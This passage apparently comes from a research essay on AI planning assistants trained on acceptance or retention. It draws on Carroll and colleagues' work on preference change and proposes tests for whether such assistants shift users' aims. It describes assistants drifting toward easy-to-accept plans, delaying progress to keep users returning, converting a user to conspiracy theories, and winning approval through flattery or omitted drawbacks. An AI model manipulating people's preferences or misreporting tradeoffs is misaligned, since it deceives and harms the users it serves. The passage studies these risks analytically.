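Looking ahead can also favour the demanding plans. Suppose that comfortable plans don't change his aim, while each demanding plan he accepts makes him keener and raises his chance of accepting the next by 10 points, up to 90%. Over ten weeks, he would accept fewer demanding plans than comfortable ones, on average 4.7 against 6, but the total for demanding plans would overtake in the seventeenth week.

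Rewarding the assistant for retention, meaning each week the clerk keeps asking, changes the calculation again. If becoming a physiotherapist takes 30 units of progress and acceptance rates stay where they began, demanding plans get him there in about 20 weeks and comfortable ones in about 50, so the assistant gets more reward by offering comfortable plans. But he might leave if he made little progress, and if he succeeded, he might return with a new aim and tell his friends. Whether rewarding retention encourages delay depends on how soon people notice that they are making little progress.

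### Which of a person's preferences should judge

When the clerk set out in January, he would have been dismayed to learn that he would lose interest in physiotherapy by March, yet in March he is content. To judge whether the assistant served him well, someone has to decide whether to go by his January view or his March one.

Developers usually train a system as if a person had a single, fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, R_θ, one for each state of mind θ the person might be in. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it can change without the person wanting something different. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person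 could come to have.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first showing at −100 and each later one at +100, so a system that adds up his scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. That seems clearly wrong, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Swimming lessons for a man who is afraid of water would fit. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot determine whether the influence is acceptable by building a better model of how people change.

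Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the judge and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences that judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards turning people into easier judges |
| Those the person has at the end | Counts any successful persuasion as good |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
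| Those at each moment, with the system barred from altering how they develop | May allow little more than doing nothing |
| Present ones, looking only one step ahead | Still allows influence within that step, and limits what the system can do |
| One set picked out as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

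An assistant that judges plans by the clerk's initial preferences would favour the demanding ones, which may look safest, but it could also keep pushing him towards work he has come to dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one, and then keeps encouraging him to write. The clerk, too, might find after a year in a clinic that he dislikes the work, and he would then need an assistant that could accept his change of mind.

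According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary training on human feedback comes closest to judging by the preferences people have at the end, because people rate an answer after reading it. Training therefore rewards whatever has won them over by then, including flattery or leaving out a drawback. OpenAI's Spec leaves the decision to the present user after reflection. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on which considerations the assistant raises. A clerk may decide differently if the assistant reminds him of his January ambition than if it reminds him how tired he has been.

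Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. They note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count, and think assistants might too.

### The case for planning assistants

A defender of planning assistants can accept most of the evidence about feeds and deny that it carries over. Feeds go wrong largely because people open them without stating a purpose, so the system has to infer what they want from their reflexes. The clerk, by contrast, has told the assistant what he wants. He can ask it why it suggested the interview rather than the anatomy course, what the quickest route to his goal would be, or whether its plans are bringing him closer to it. He can also show a plan to a friend or a rival company's assistant. Few people can question a feed like this. In the tests of sponsored flights, a short instruction from the user removed most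 of the slant.

Planning may also protect people from their own impulses. Someone who plans the week on Sunday is not yet facing Thursday evening's temptations, so the considered self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is more likely to make the choice. An assistant can then hold people to such decisions. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. A good assistant could also remind the clerk of the aim he stated in January and ask whether he still holds it, which might preserve his ends better than his own memory would.

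The clerk's ends would be influenced even if he had no assistant, because his employer, his family and the adverts on his train all affect what he wants. Giving up physiotherapy may also be the right decision, and he may reach it sooner because the assistant helped him find out what the job is like.

This argument is persuasive about the risk of misreading people's aims. A stated aim gives developers a better training signal than clicks and users a standard for rejecting a plan. The argument is weaker about changes in the aim, because someone whose aim has changed will question plans in light of the new aim and be satisfied with the answers. The same system also writes the plans and explains them, and training on approval can affect both. Reminding people of their original aims should help, but developers have to want to do this even when it makes people accept fewer plans. The experiments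 on assistants described earlier did not test whether assistants help people carry out considered aims over months, so this benefit, like the harm, is unproven.

### Five predictions and how to test them

The evidence from feeds supports five predictions about assistants trained on people's responses. Most tests of these predictions require researchers to measure aims the same way before and after people use an assistant, for example by asking them to rank a fixed set of fully described futures. Trials could begin with aims that matter less than a career, such as learning an instrument.

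Assistants trained on whether users accept their plans should drift towards plans that are easy to accept but do little for the stated aim. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people accepted recommendations based on their actual preferences more often than those based on their ideals, but felt they benefited less from reading them. Researchers could test the prediction without measuring people's aims. They could train one copy of a model on acceptance and another on expert judgements of progress, then ask career advisers to rate the plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If the two sets of plans remained equally useful after many rounds of training, the prediction would be wrong.

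Some effects should outlast the assistant, because people who accept its plans make commitments. On X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. Course fees, a lease or a resignation would be harder to undo than a follow. Nobody randomised the follows on X, so this mechanism is uncertain, but a trial of assistants could randomise commitments. Researchers could give some people plans with refundable deposits and others plans with non-refundable ones, then withdraw the assistant and measure everyone's aims six months later. If aims returned to their starting point in both groups, the prediction would fail. If they stayed changed to the same degree in both, something other than the commitments would be preserving the effect.

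Users' aims should change only slightly from week to week. After people switched on X's algorithm, their political opinions shifted by an average of about 0.017 standard deviations a week. If the weekly effects kept adding up, the shift would reach about 0.9 standard deviations in a year. They may not, since people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithm held much the same opinions as its established users. A trial would need at least 3,200 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. A shift of a third of a standard deviation within two months would refute the prediction if it was a shift in aims rather than in beliefs, which can move that far in a single conversation with a chatbot that argues openly.

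Training on retention should carry more risk than training on the next answer. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes much further than the myopic one did. Carroll and colleagues have since proved a related result for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. A system that adds up scores as the person gives them will cause the change if it looks far enough ahead and the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it. The sailing club example meets the condition on averages, since 85% is more than 60%.

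Training may not produce such a detour in practice. Williams and colleagues found that training over several exchanges became unstable, and rewarding retention may also penalise assistants whose users make no progress. A company could test the prediction by training one copy of an assistant on immediate ratings and another on use three months later, then randomly assigning people to the two copies. If people's aims changed no more with the second copy than with the first, the prediction would fail for that system. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable system might still behave differently.

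Finally, stating an aim should make an assistant less likely to misread it, but should not protect the aim from change. The best evidence for the first prediction is the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues. The evidence for the second is weaker, because feeds have been shown to change opinions but no experiment has yet isolated a lasting change in ends. A trial could ask half the participants to write down their aim at the start, and give half of each group an assistant that favours comfortable plans. Those who wrote down an aim should regret fewer of the plans they accept. If their aims also stayed the same with either assistant, while the other participants' aims diverged depending on which assistant they used, then stating an aim would protect it better than the recommender evidence suggests.
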